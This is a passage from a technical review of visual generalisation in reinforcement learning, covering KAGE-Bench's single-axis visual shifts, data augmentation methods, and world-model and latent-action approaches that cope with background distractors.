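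The best agent in the house test combined TD-MPC2 with fixed features from the pretrained vision model DINOv2, and kept 80% success. De Oliveira and colleagues tried pretraining only on a small scale, by giving PPO an encoder already trained on the puzzle with other photographs. This cut the steps needed for 5 photographs from 7.80 million to 7.03 million, but success on unseen photographs stayed below 1%. They leave large pretrained encoders to future work. Such an encoder might recognise fur or sky in any photograph, but the agent would still have to learn where each patch belongs.

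## Changing one visual feature at a time in KAGE-Bench

A new photograph in SPGym changes every colour, edge and texture on the tiles at once, so when an agent fails, we can't tell which of them it relied on. This is even harder to tell in Procgen, because a new level also changes the layout. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore built KAGE-Env, a game in which an experimenter can change the background, the lighting or the look of the main character separately, and KAGE-Bench, a set of tests in this game. KAGE stands for Known-Axis Generalization Evaluation, where an axis is one aspect of the picture, such as its lighting.

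### A run of 500 steps

The agent steers a figure across ground that steps up and down. At each time step, the agent sees one 128 × 128 pixel colour image and presses any combination of left, right and jump, giving eight possible actions. Every episode lasts 500 time steps. The figure runs at about one pixel per time step, so a perfect run covers about 500 pixels, and a run succeeds if it covers at least 490.

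With the default settings, the reward for each step is

R = 0.2 × (new ground) − 10 × [jump pressed] − 5 × [no horizontal movement] − 0.1,

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. New ground is the distance beyond the furthest point the figure has reached so far, so running back and forth earns nothing extra. Running 500 pixels without jumping would earn 100 − 50 = 50. A jump costs as much as 50 pixels of new ground bring in, so a good agent jumps only where the ground requires it. The best average return in training was −9.3, close to the −10 that a full run with six jumps would earn.

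The latent state has to include the figure's position and velocity, and the furthest point it has reached, because the reward depends on that point. One image doesn't show all of this, so the game is partially observable. Cherepanov and colleagues call it a visual POMDP. KAGE-Env has 93 settings, some of which alter gravity or other physics, but the tests don't change those.

### Thirty-four pairs

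Each test pairs a training renderer with a test renderer, and the pairs fall into six groups. The ten background pairs mostly replace plain black with colours, noise or pictures, or one picture with another. Nine filter pairs alter the finished image, for example its brightness, hue or sharpness. Six distractor pairs add moving shapes or characters that have no effect on the run. Five pairs change the agent's appearance, for example from a teal circle to a skeleton, and three "effects" pairs add point lights. The single layout pair changes only the colour of the platforms, from cyan to red.

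The groups are less separate than their names suggest. A light that radiates from the centre of the screen counts as a filter, not an effect. The platforms are cyan by default, and the filter that rotates every hue by 180 degrees turns cyan into red, so this filter should produce the layout change along with others. One appearance pair changes both shape and colour, from a teal circle to a pink line, although Cherepanov and colleagues describe every pair as changing exactly one parameter.

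### From pictures to actions

To say what such a change can do to an agent, Cherepanov and colleagues use the induced state policy, the agent's action probabilities in each latent state. For a reactive policy π and a renderer q, it is

π_q(a | z) = Σₓ π(a | x) q(x | z).

The sum averages the agent's responses to all the images the renderer might draw in state z, weighting each response by the probability of its image. The theorem states that the agent's behaviour under q has exactly the same distribution as the behaviour of an agent that sees z directly and follows π_q.

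The proof takes three steps. First, in state z, the renderer draws an image x and the agent picks an action from π(a | x). The agent sees only x, so z affects the action only through x, and averaging π(a | x) over the possible images gives π_q(a | z). Next, the environment draws the new state from p(z′ | z, a), which doesn't involve the image. Finally, the agent that sees images and the agent that follows π_q start from the same distribution ρ, choose actions with the same probabilities in each state and move by the same transition function. By induction over time steps, every sequence of states and actions has the same probability for both agents, so anything computed from the sequence, including return, distance and success, has the same distribution.

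If q is the training renderer and q̃ the test renderer, it follows that

gap(π) = J(π_q) − J(π_q̃),

where J is the expected return in the MDP over latent states, which is the same for both terms. A visual shift is therefore equivalent to a change of policy in a fixed task.

Suppose a simpler game has three pits, and the agent has to jump over each of them to finish. It jumps with probability 0.95 when it recognises a pit and 0.10 when it doesn't. Under the training renderer it recognises every pit, so it finishes with probability 0.95³, or 86%. A new renderer draws each pit in an unfamiliar way half the time. The induced probability of jumping is then

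½ × 0.95 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.525,

and the agent finishes with probability 0.525³, or 14%. Its chance of making any one jump has fallen by less than half, but its chance of finishing has fallen by more than four fifths, because it has to get all three right.

The argument works only for reactive policies. An agent with memory might jump at the second pit because of what it saw at the first, so the current latent state alone would no longer determine its action probabilities. A visual shift would still act only through the agent's choices, but the matching policy in the latent MDP would also need memory.

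A renderer with a memory causes the same difficulty. Suppose the new renderer chooses one appearance for all three pits at the start of each episode. The agent still jumps at the first pit with probability 0.525, but it now finishes with probability ½ × 0.95³ + ½ × 0.10³, or 43%, instead of 14%. Some KAGE-Bench pairs have this kind of renderer. When the test uses purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, for example, the game picks one colour per episode. Similarly, a moving shape is always near its position in the previous frame. Applying the theorem to each background separately and averaging the results can repair the argument, as can counting the moving shapes as part of the latent state, like the ducks in the park.

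The theorem holds without the block assumption and for any policy, good or bad. It rules out changed dynamics or rewards as the cause of a gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap will be or whether a better encoder would have prevented it.

### What PPO lost

Cherepanov and colleagues trained PPO with a small convolutional network that received a single frame as input. For each pair, they made ten runs of 25 million steps. About every 4.9 million steps, they tested the current policy on 128 episodes under each renderer, and they kept the best value of each measure from each run. The game can simulate up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, but training runs at about 52,000 steps per second. The 340 runs took about 500 processor-hours.

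The table shows the averages for each group. The losses are percentages of the training value, so a fall in success from 83% to 11% is a loss of about 87%.

| Group | Pairs | Success in training | Success at test | Loss of success | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 83% | 11% | 86.8% | 11.7% |
| Effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80.5% | 20.8% |
| Layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 62.8% | 4.0% |
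| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53.3% | 30.5% |
| Distractors | 6 | 81% | 56% | 30.9% | 4.0% |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21.1% | 2.4% |

Eight of the nine filters reduced the agent's success by at least 80%, and the other, a mild pixelation, reduced it by 34%. The effects of the distractors varied far more. Adding characters of 27 different kinds to the level had no measurable effect on an agent that looked like a skeleton. When the agent was a teal circle, seven moving teal circles cut its success from 75% to 6%, while indigo circles cut it from 99% to 57%.

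Lookalikes might make the test unfair, since an image with eight identical figures wouldn't show which one the agent controls. The default distractor shapes are smaller than the agent's figure, so size probably distinguishes them. But in training there was only one teal circle on the screen, so the agent had no reason to learn to identify its figure by size.

In a summary for general readers, Cherepanov and colleagues write that the character's appearance barely matters. Success fell only from 60% to 55% when a clown replaced a skeleton, which fits this claim. But it fell from 80% to 55% when a pink line replaced a teal circle, so the claim is too strong. Changes to the character may do less harm than other changes because the camera follows it. An agent that always runs to the right stays in much the same part of the screen, so it may not need to locate itself on the screen.

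### A black background or three pictures

In the five background pairs where the agent trained in front of plain black, it lost between 92% and 99% of its success. In the other five it lost at most 19%, so the average for the background group describes none of its pairs well.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Purple, lime, indigo | 90% | 1% |
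| Red, green, blue | Purple, lime, indigo | 80% | 65% |
| Black | 128 pictures | 90% | 6% |
| One picture | Another picture | 94% | 85% |
| Three pictures | Another picture | 77% | 78% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same test colours. Adding two training colours raised test success from 1% to 65%, although PPO has no invariance penalty and received no colour labels. Song and colleagues found the same effect in their synthetic tasks. With three pictures, the loss disappeared.

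Black may be an especially poor background to train on. The network receives a black pixel as three zeros, and zero times any weight is zero, so the background adds nothing to the network's first layer. As a result, training doesn't push the weights towards values that would cancel out a background. Once the background is purple, every filter that passes over it produces some output, of a kind the later layers didn't receive in training. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

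The results for a single picture look surprising beside those of Luo and colleagues, whose agents all did badly when one still background replaced another. In KAGE-Env, the picture scrolls behind the ground, by default at half the speed of the camera, so the agent sees the same kind of ledge in front of many parts of the picture. This gives the agent some of the variety of several backgrounds. The number of training backgrounds is therefore only a rough measure of how much an agent can learn from them.

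Cherepanov and colleagues also trained an agent on black and tested it on a growing set of colours, first black and white, then black, white and red, and so on up to five. Success fell with each added colour, but it could fall even if all the new colours were equally hard, because the test divides its episodes equally among the colours. An agent that always succeeded on black and always failed on the other colours would score 50% with two colours, 33% with three and 20% with five.

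### Coloured rectangles and shifted pictures

Cherepanov and colleagues also tested several data augmentation methods on eight of the hardest pairs, which covered every group except agent appearance. Two of the methods, DrQ and SVEA, change how an agent estimates the long-run value Q(x, a) of taking action a after seeing image x.

DrQ comes from Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. It pads an 84 × 84 image by 4 pixels on each side and cuts out a random 84 × 84 window, which shifts the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. The method assumes that a shift T leaves the values unchanged, so that Q(x, a) = Q(T(x), a). An agent normally trains its estimate towards a target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next image x′. DrQ averages that value over K shifted copies:

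y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q(Tₖ(x′), a′ₖ).

Each a′ₖ is an action that the current policy picks for the k-th copy. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and two copies that give values of 9 and 11, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. DrQ also trains on several shifted copies of the current image, all with the same target. Averaging makes the targets less noisy, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that it clearly improved SAC on simulated robots. They designed the method to learn from less experience, not to handle a change of renderer.

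Stronger alterations, such as random colours, can make training unstable. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, trace the problem to targets that vary too much. If the agent misjudges a heavily altered x′, the mistake enters the target and spreads to other estimates. Their method, SVEA, computes the target from the unaltered next image and strongly alters only the current one. The agent learns to give the current image the same value with or without the alteration.

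RAD applied to PPO was the only augmentation method that learned the game on KAGE-Bench. It covered part of the image with a coloured rectangle. It reached 100% success in training on all eight pairs and did better than plain PPO at test on seven of them. Test success rose from 6% with plain PPO to 34% with RAD among the seven lookalike shapes, from 4% to 23% under four point lights and from 1% to 3% after the change of hue. In front of white noise, the average return improved from −1,979 to −304. Despite these improvements, most of the loss in performance remained. Part of RAD's advantage over plain PPO may come from the software, since the RAD agent used a separate implementation and plain PPO never reached 100% in training on these pairs.

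The exception was the change from cyan to red platforms, where success fell from 32% with plain PPO to 4% with RAD. The rectangles may have caused this by training the agent to ignore patches of unexpected colour, which is useful for backgrounds but not for the platforms it runs on. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The best alteration also depends on what changes at test time. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two alterations on simulated control tasks. Passing the image through a random convolution, which changes its colours, worked better when the test changed colours, while blending the image half and half with an unrelated photograph worked better when the test played videos in the background.

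The remaining methods (RAD with random cropping and resizing, CURL, DrQ and SVEA) each succeeded in only about 1% of training episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues suspect that these methods disturb the positions of things on the screen, which the agent needs to judge its distance from a ledge and time its jumps. This is plausible for cropping and resizing, which changes apparent distances and sometimes cuts the agent's character out of the picture.

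This explanation is less convincing for DrQ, because a shift moves the figure and the ledge together and leaves the distance between them the same. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that random shifts helped a DQN-like agent learn Atari games, where timing and position matter too. CURL, DrQ and SVEA also differ from the successful agent, PPO, because they learn from stored experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. Running DrQ without its shifts, or with coloured rectangles instead, would distinguish between the two explanations. Until then, the failed runs are little use for judging how well DrQ and SVEA cope with a visual change, since the success rate of an agent that succeeds 1% of the time in training can hardly fall any further.

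### Falling just short

Measuring only distance in this game can make a harmful filter look harmless. With a filter that jitters the colours at every step, the average distance was 421 pixels, slightly higher than the 407 in training, but success fell from 80% to 7%.

Return can also mislead. With red platforms, the average test return was −280, better than the −409 of the agent-appearance group, yet the success rate was 32%, compared with 60% for the appearance group. The main reason is that some training runs never learned the game, and their large penalties lower the average return. The standard errors are evidence of this. Nine perfect runs and one complete failure would give a success rate of 90% with a standard error of 10 points, which appears repeatedly in the results. A rate of 60% with an error of 16 points fits six perfect runs and four failures. Success is less sensitive to these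 failures because a failed run counts as 0 in the success rate, whereas its return is typically around −1,000 or lower.

Success is also a flawed measure because it depends on speed. An agent that wastes more than about 10 of its 500 steps fails, even if it would have covered the required 490 pixels soon afterwards. When a filter removed all colour, success fell from 100% to 2%, but the agent still covered 436 pixels on average. At that pace it would have reached 490 after about 560 steps. In front of white noise, success was 1% and the agent covered only 124 pixels. Cherepanov and colleagues explain that they set the threshold close to a full run and did not tune it to exaggerate the gaps. A longer time limit would still make the loss from some filters look much smaller, but it would probably raise success in front of noise very little.

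An agent can also succeed without using the image. Cherepanov and colleagues tried a fixed policy that holds down right and jump at every step, and it succeeded in 59% of episodes. This is a higher success rate than the trained agent's at test in every group except agent appearance, and more than five times its 11% under filters. Since the fixed policy ignores the image, its induced state policy is the same under every renderer, and its generalisation gap is zero. But its return is about −5,000, because each of its 500 jump presses carries a 10-point penalty, while the trained agent's return under filters was −652. A high success rate is therefore evidence of skill only if the return is good too, which is why Cherepanov and colleagues read the two together. A fully random policy never succeeded and had a return of −3,892.

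KAGE-Bench records the highest training score and the highest test score from each run, even when they come from different checkpoints, which inflates the test scores. Suppose the five evaluations of a run give training success of 60%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100%, and test success of 5%, 30%, 12%, 8% and 6%. The benchmark records 100% and 30%, a loss of 70%, but the final agent lost 94%. Somebody who has to choose an agent before seeing the test conditions would probably choose the final one.

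Chance raises the best score a little more. With 128 episodes, an agent whose true success rate is 10% will often score two or three points higher or lower, so the best of five such scores averages about 13%. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the best checkpoint to find out whether an agent can close the gap at any point in training. The choice is reasonable for that question, and it makes the collapses more convincing, since the agents failed even at their best. It is less suitable for estimating how an agent would perform in use.

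### What one frame hides

A single frame doesn't show whether a jumping figure is rising or falling, which could limit the agent even before any visual shift. The effect seems to be small. Ten runs with single frames averaged 100% success in one of the training settings, so the agent can finish the level without knowing its velocity, perhaps because the right action in mid-air is usually to keep running.

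Extra frames might matter more at test time. The lookalike shapes drift on their own while the figure responds to the buttons, so an agent could use two or three frames and the actions between them to work out which circle it controls. Random noise and colour jitter change at every step, so an agent could partly average them out over several frames. PPO in KAGE-Env has an option to stack four frames, but the main experiments did not use it. Turning it on would show how much of each loss is due to the missing frames, although the theorem would then need a latent state that includes the recent past.

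### How general is the ranking?

Cherepanov and colleagues present KAGE-Bench as a diagnostic tool and warn against treating its order of difficulty as universal. All the results come from one two-dimensional game with stylised changes, and the tests include no new camera angles or perspectives. They also picked the 34 pairs after a preliminary search with PPO, keeping some that were easy for PPO and some that were very hard. Other agents may fail on different pairs, so this selection can favour a new method when it is compared with PPO. An equally good agent with different weaknesses would tend to beat PPO on the pairs that were hard for PPO.

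The order of difficulty was different in tests on a physical robot. In *Mask World Model* (2026), robot policies learned four tasks from 50 demonstrations each and then faced new tablecloths, brighter or dimmer light, or objects in new colours, one change at a time. The paper's own method succeeded 56.3% of the time under new lighting and 42.5% with new colours. Its average over the three changes was 42.1%, which implies about 27.5% with new tablecloths if each change counts equally. Lighting was therefore the mildest change for the robot and one of the harshest in the game. However, the two studies changed lighting in different ways. The robot's whole room became brighter or dimmer, while the game added separate points of light.

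Even within KAGE-Bench, the ranking depends on the training background. With only the five pairs that start from black, the background group would have a loss of about 96% and rank above filters. With only the other five, it would have a loss of about 7% and rank last.

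## World models and latent actions trained among distractors

The PPO agent in KAGE-Bench picks each action directly from the current image. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 instead rely on a world model, which predicts the results of an action. DreamerV3 uses these predictions to train its policy, and TD-MPC2 uses them to plan at every step.

### Errors that grow with each predicted step

A typical world model has an encoder that turns the image xₜ into a code cₜ, a dynamics model d that predicts the next code from the current code and action, and a reward model. To look several steps ahead, the agent encodes one real image and then feeds the dynamics model its own output:

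ĉₜ₊₁ = d(cₜ, aₜ), ĉₜ₊₂ = d(ĉₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁), and so on.

Suppose that new wallpaper shifts the first code by e₀. If the dynamics model multiplies the difference between two codes by at most L and adds an error of at most ε of its own at each step, the error after H steps is at most

Lᴴ e₀ + ε (1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹).

With L = 1.3, e₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0, this limit is 0.37 after five steps and 1.38 after ten. With L = 0.8, the initial error would shrink to 0.03 after five steps. But ε is likely to rise too, because the dynamics model was never trained on codes like these.

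*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem makes visual shifts harder for world models than for model-free agents, which learn a policy or action values without predicting future states. The growth is limited to a single plan, because a planner that sees a new image after every real step starts again from a fresh code. The paper's results only partly support its argument. Among eight existing methods trained on clean images and tested with distractors, TD-MPC2 had the lowest mean score. But DreamerV3, which also relies on long predictions, did slightly better than the model-free agent DrQ-v2 on one set of tasks and clearly better on the other.

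### The Distracting Control Suite

Much of the research on world models among distractors uses the benchmark from *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021). It adds changes of camera position, object colour and background video to six DeepMind Control tasks but keeps the physics the same. Each distractor can stay fixed during an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame, and its strength can be set from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.1, the camera can swing by up to 9 degrees and each colour channel can move by up to a tenth of its range.

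In their first experiment, Stone and colleagues trained agents on clean images and added distractors only at test time. The best methods lost half their score at a camera strength of 0.2 and at a colour strength of 0.6. For backgrounds, blending in less than 10% of a video was enough. In the second experiment, Stone and colleagues also trained the agents among distractors and tested them on both the training videos and 30 new ones. With more training videos, scores on those videos fell, while scores on new videos rose and then levelled off.

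The third experiment combined all three distractors, which reduced performance more than their separate effects would suggest. At the easy level with moving distractors, SAC with random cropping kept 72% of its clean score when only the camera moved, 80% when only the colours changed and 75% when only the background did. If these effects were independent, the agent would have kept 43% with all three combined, but it kept 32%. At the medium level, agents barely did better than one whose camera faced backwards and couldn't see the task.

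### Consistent predictions from altered images

VIGOR tries to make a world model's predictions the same whatever an image looks like. Half the images in each training batch get a weak alteration, a small random shift. The other half get a shift followed by a strong alteration, which by default blends in an unrelated picture. The dynamics model starts from the code of an altered image and predicts several steps ahead. At each step h, training reduces

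‖ĉₜ₊ₕ − c′ₜ₊ₕ‖²,

where c′ₜ₊ₕ is the code of the real image at that step after only a weak alteration. So a prediction that starts from a heavily altered kitchen has to arrive at the codes of the ordinary one. A second loss pulls together the codes of the weakly and strongly altered versions of the same image, to stop the encoder from drifting.

Park and colleagues tested VIGOR by training agents in clean environments and then exposing them, without further training, to seven kinds of visual distraction, including new background colours and videos. The table gives mean returns over ten runs for each of six tasks from the DeepMind Control suite and four robot manipulation tasks from Robosuite.

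| Method | Control suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, built on TD-MPC2 | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

The improvement over TD-MPC2 is large, but the lead over SRM, a model-free method that trains on images with some spatial frequencies removed, is only 3.4% on the control suite. On Robosuite the lead is 44%, but it falls to 16% when the average excludes the best and worst quarters of the results, and the uncertainty ranges then overlap. Adding the same losses to DreamerV3 raised its mean from 635 to 768 on the control suite and from 64 to 98 on Robosuite, so the method works with more than one world model.

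On two Robosuite tasks, VIGOR kept 46% of its score without the prediction loss and 88% without the encoder loss. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the dynamics model was amplifying errors that the encoder loss alone could not remove. But the prediction loss also trains the encoder, because each prediction starts from an encoded image, so part of the gain may come from a better initial encoding. Measuring the gap between predictions from clean and distracted images at each step would separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues compare these predictions mainly in two-dimensional plots, where VIGOR's stay close together.

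Like other data augmentation methods, VIGOR depends on which alterations its designer chooses. It also performed well on three tasks when random colour filters or SRM's frequency masking replaced the blended pictures. None of these alterations changes the viewpoint much, and Park and colleagues report that unseen camera rotations remain difficult.

### Splitting the code by what actions control

Some methods train world models among distractors and try to identify the distractors from the data. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) builds the exogenous block MDP into the latent code. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the code of the next image without reconstructing its pixels. This saves the effort of predicting every pixel but allows collapse, a trivial solution in which the encoder gives every image the same code and every prediction is correct.

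CF-JEPA divides a code of 192 numbers into a controllable part of 128 and an uncontrollable part of 64. One network predicts the next controllable part from the current one and the action. A smaller network predicts the next uncontrollable part without seeing the action. Two further losses train the encoder so that the agent's action can be predicted from the controllable parts of two consecutive codes but not from the uncontrollable parts. A last loss, taken from the earlier model LeWM, prevents collapse by spreading the codes out. The agent then receives a picture of its goal and plans how to reach it using only the controllable part.

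The training data are recorded movements without rewards, with 0.9 to 2.3 million frames per task. Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the picture and never cover the part that shows the task. They compared CF-JEPA with LeWM and with SMWM, the method of *Sensorimotor World Models*, which predicts actions from the whole code. The table shows the percentage of goals reached.

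| Task | Rectangles | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 0 | 86 | 66 | 61 |
| Reacher | 2 | 7 | 10 | 48 |
| PushT (pushing a block) | 0 | 96 | 83 | 78 |
| PushT | 2 | 1 | 86 | 87 |
| PushT | 64 | – | 27 | 57 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 0 | 87 | 99 | 95 |
| TwoRoom | 2 | 33 | 98 | 95 |
| TwoRoom | 32 | – | 46 | 82 |

With two rectangles, CF-JEPA is clearly better than SMWM only on Reacher. On two other tasks, its advantage appears with many rectangles, where SMWM's averages combine successful and collapsed runs. On a fourth task, moving a cube with a robot arm, the two methods performed similarly even with 128 rectangles. This task tests vision only weakly, because the controls move the gripper directly to a position and the agent can succeed with its current view completely covered. Byrd and colleagues therefore added a task in which the agent controls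 the joints and has to see where the arm is. With 16 rectangles and the strictest definition of success, CF-JEPA reached 35% of goals and SMWM 22%, with wide variation between runs.

The agent was trained among distractors, and the test rectangles had new colours, positions and speeds but came from the same random process as those in training. The only test under changed conditions was an easier one, with the rectangles removed. There, a PushT model trained with rectangles reached 87% of goals, compared with 78% for the model trained without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that the loss that spreads out the codes forces the model to fill the uncontrollable part with something, and a clean PushT screen contains only information about the task. Consistent with this, training with rectangles made the block's position and angle easier to read from the controllable part.

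### Predicting reward and the next code

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, use rewards to decide what to keep. Dreamer-style models have to reconstruct each image from its code, so they earn credit for recording the leaves on a tree as well as the traffic lights. The new method, VIBES, drops reconstruction and maximises the average of

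Σₜ [ log p(cₜ | cₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(cₜ | all earlier codes, images and actions) + log p(rₜ | cₜ, aₜ) ].

The last term favours codes that predict the reward rₜ. The first two compare two predictions of the next code, one made by the dynamics model from only the previous code and action, and the other made by a second network, the adversary, from the whole history. If the adversary predicts better, the code has left out information that helps predict future codes.

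Suppose the code records a ball's position but not its direction. The dynamics model assigns the ball's true next position a probability of 0.5, while the adversary, which also receives the earlier frames, assigns it 0.9. The comparison contributes log(0.5 ÷ 0.9), or about −0.59. If the code also includes the direction, both assign 0.9 and the penalty is zero.

A code can omit the leaves without penalty, because neither network then has to predict them. But a code that recorded every leaf and its movement could also reach the maximum, and Freed and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't discard distractors by itself. The code's limited capacity encourages the encoder to discard them, since the code is a vector of 50 numbers with a fixed norm, plus a little random noise. Freed and colleagues prove that if some encoder and model can make both predictions perfect, every optimal solution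 groups histories into a bisimulation. The noise makes perfect prediction impossible in any task where the reward depends on the history, because any history could in principle produce any code. A more general theorem covers the noisy encoder and shows that the objective measures how much relevant information the code is missing.

On the Distracting Control Suite, VIBES trained with all three distractors at the easy level and four background videos, then faced four different videos at test time. This tests new appearances more narrowly than VIGOR's test does, because the agent had already trained with moving backgrounds, and the camera and colours varied in the same ways as in training. After 500,000 steps, VIBES averaged 701 over six tasks. HRSSM, an earlier method that combines a bisimulation loss with masked images, averaged 599, DreamerV3 277 and DBC 68. When Freed and colleagues put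 image reconstruction back into their model, its average fell to 417. The model without the adversary averaged 606, still above every earlier method in the comparison. Much of the gain therefore came from predicting the reward and the next code through a narrow channel, which fits what Luo and colleagues found about self-prediction.

A second experiment used the same 88 indoor scenes as backgrounds in training and testing, so it did not test new appearances. A simulated robot arm lifted a cube or turned a tap. VIBES scored 562 and 757 on the two tasks, against 607 and 851 for a DreamerV3 model with three times as many parameters and about twice as much experience. The differences were not statistically significant. The models differed more in how closely their codes grouped images with the same background. For each image of the cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other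 episodes with the most similar codes. For DreamerV3, 41% of these neighbours had the same background as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES and about 1% expected for an encoder that ignored backgrounds.

### The traffic light

CF-JEPA keeps the features that actions control, while VIBES keeps those that predict reward. Both would discard ducks beside a path, but only VIBES would keep a traffic light, which the agent can't control but which helps predict its reward.

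Suppose a car reaches a junction where the light is red or green with equal probability. The reward is 1 for crossing on green, −10 for crossing on red and 0 for waiting. An agent that sees the light crosses only on green and averages 0.5 per junction. An agent whose code leaves out the light would average −4.5 by crossing, so its best choice is to wait every time and get 0. The car's actions never change the light, so the first rule puts the light in the uncontrollable part of the code, which CF-JEPA doesn't use for planning. The second rule keeps the light because the reward for crossing depends on it.

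Whether the controllable or the uncontrollable part encodes the traffic light in practice may also depend on how the driver behaved in the training data. If the driver obeyed the lights, a red light helps to predict braking, just as a duck on the path helps to predict the actions of an agent that stops for ducks. Encoding the light is then useful in the controllable part, and the adversarial loss pushes it out of the uncontrollable part.

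The target in Reacher is a mild version of the traffic light. In Freed and colleagues' version of the task, the target appears at a random place, the arm can't move it, and the reward depends on reaching it. VIBES scored 930, and the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on what actions influence and neglect the target. VIBES without the adversary scored 925, so the adversary wasn't responsible for the success. DBC scored only 89 even though its loss involves rewards, so such a loss isn't enough. CF-JEPA's experiment on Reacher avoids the problem because the goal is given as a separate picture.

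Under the reward rule, a robot rewarded only for washing dishes may learn a code that ignores the kitchen door, even though the robot can open it. If its next job is to close the door, it has to learn a new code. Freed and colleagues list this among the limitations of VIBES. A code that keeps everything the robot can control would still represent the door, and it can be learned before anyone has defined a reward.

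### Inferring actions from video

CF-JEPA's division depends on recorded actions, which most videos lack. Latent action models try to infer them. An inverse model I looks at two consecutive images and outputs a short list of numbers, the latent action u. A forward model F receives the first image and u and predicts the second:

u = I(x, x′), x̂′ = F(x, u).

Training both to reduce ‖x̂′ − x′‖² should make u encode whatever changed. A policy then learns to predict latent actions from images in all the videos. Finally, a small network learns from a few labelled examples to translate latent actions into real ones.

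When only a robot arm moves, most of the change between frames is the effect of its action. This may no longer hold when the background also moves. Suppose the arm's movement changes 4 pixels and the background's changes 60, each unpredicted pixel adds 1 to the error, and the latent action u can describe only one of the movements. The error is then 60 if u describes the arm and 4 if it describes the background. Training therefore favours describing the background, and the policy then learns to imitate the background's movement.

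Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how serious this is. They recorded 5,000 expert episodes for each of four tasks, with 60 background videos, slight camera shake and colour changes. The standard method, LAPO, learned latent actions from which a linear probe could barely recover the true ones. Their modified version, LAOM, cut the probe's error by a factor of eight through four changes. It compares images up to ten steps apart, as in multi-step inverse dynamics, predicts codes instead of pixels, trains on altered images, and enlarges the latent action from 128 numbers to 8,192. The last change is questionable progress, because a latent action that large describes nearly everything that happens, including the true action. The resulting policies were at most twice as good as LAPO's, and only slightly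 better than policies trained to imitate the few labelled episodes directly.

Using the labels earlier gave the larger gain. Nikulin and colleagues also trained the latent actions to predict the true actions in the labelled episodes that the last stage already needs, at most 128 of the 5,000. The policies then reached on average 44% of the score of an agent that had imitated all 5,000 episodes with labels, about four times as much as without this supervision. Shrinking the latent actions from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16% with the supervision, compared with 63% without it.

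Most of these tests measured learning among distractors, but a separate one used background videos that no model had seen. In that test, the supervised version predicted actions better than an ordinary inverse model trained only on the labelled episodes. When the unlabelled videos showed three other simulated bodies, the method did no better than imitating the labelled episodes from scratch, which makes learning from arbitrary video look less promising.

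### What the labels contribute

*Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* uses a linear model of an exogenous block MDP to explain both the failure and its prevention. The forward model has to predict the next background, but its only source of information about that background is the latent action u. If the background varies enough, every latent action that minimises the prediction error therefore depends on the next background. The paper also demonstrates this leak of information into u with real robot videos and copies in which a simulated robot of another type makes the same movement. The inverse model received the first frame from an original video and the second from its copy. If u described only the movement, the forward model would have generated an image of the original robot in its new position, but the image was much closer to the simulated robot.

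Labels help because they stay the same when the background changes. Let y be any target that the model predicts from u through a linear map W, let E be the average squared error of this prediction, and let η be the most that y can change, in squared distance, when only the backgrounds do. If u and ũ are the latent actions for the same movement in front of two backgrounds, then on average

‖W(u − ũ)‖² ≤ 6E + 3η.

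The bound holds because the difference is the sum of the two prediction errors and the change in y, and the square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares. True actions have η = 0. The argument uses no other property specific to actions, so other targets could replace them, as could training on the same movement in front of two backgrounds. In this sense the 2025 title is too strong, because latent actions need some signal that separates the agent from the background, and labels are one source of it.

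The bound covers only the directions of u that W uses. It controls the whole latent action only if y has at least as many dimensions as u, but a simulated body has at most a few dozen joints, while LAOM's latent action has 8,192 dimensions. The rest of u can still encode the background. The paper suggests optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, as the target in place of actions, but optical flow also includes background motion, such as a passing car.

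### Masks instead of labels

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, supply the missing signal by marking where the agent is. Their method, MaskLAM, outlines the agent using SAM 2.1, a pretrained model that outlines objects in video, and counts prediction errors only inside that outline. Errors in the background therefore don't affect u. The inverse and forward models still take the whole image as input, so they can use the ground under a robot's feet or the object in its gripper.

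The table compares the methods with distractors present, on four control-suite tasks and ten from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Probe error measures how poorly a linear probe recovers the true actions. Scores are percentages of the expert's score.

| Method | Control suite: probe error | Control suite: score | Meta-World: probe error | Meta-World: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 0.51 | 8 | 0.31 | 64 |
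| LAOF (optical flow) | 0.51 | 9 | 0.45 | 58 |
| LAPO-Slots (separate objects) | 0.66 | 5 | 0.25 | 83 |
| LAOM with labels | 0.22 | 57 | 0.14 | 78 |
| MaskLAM | 0.23 | 36 | 0.09 | 83 |

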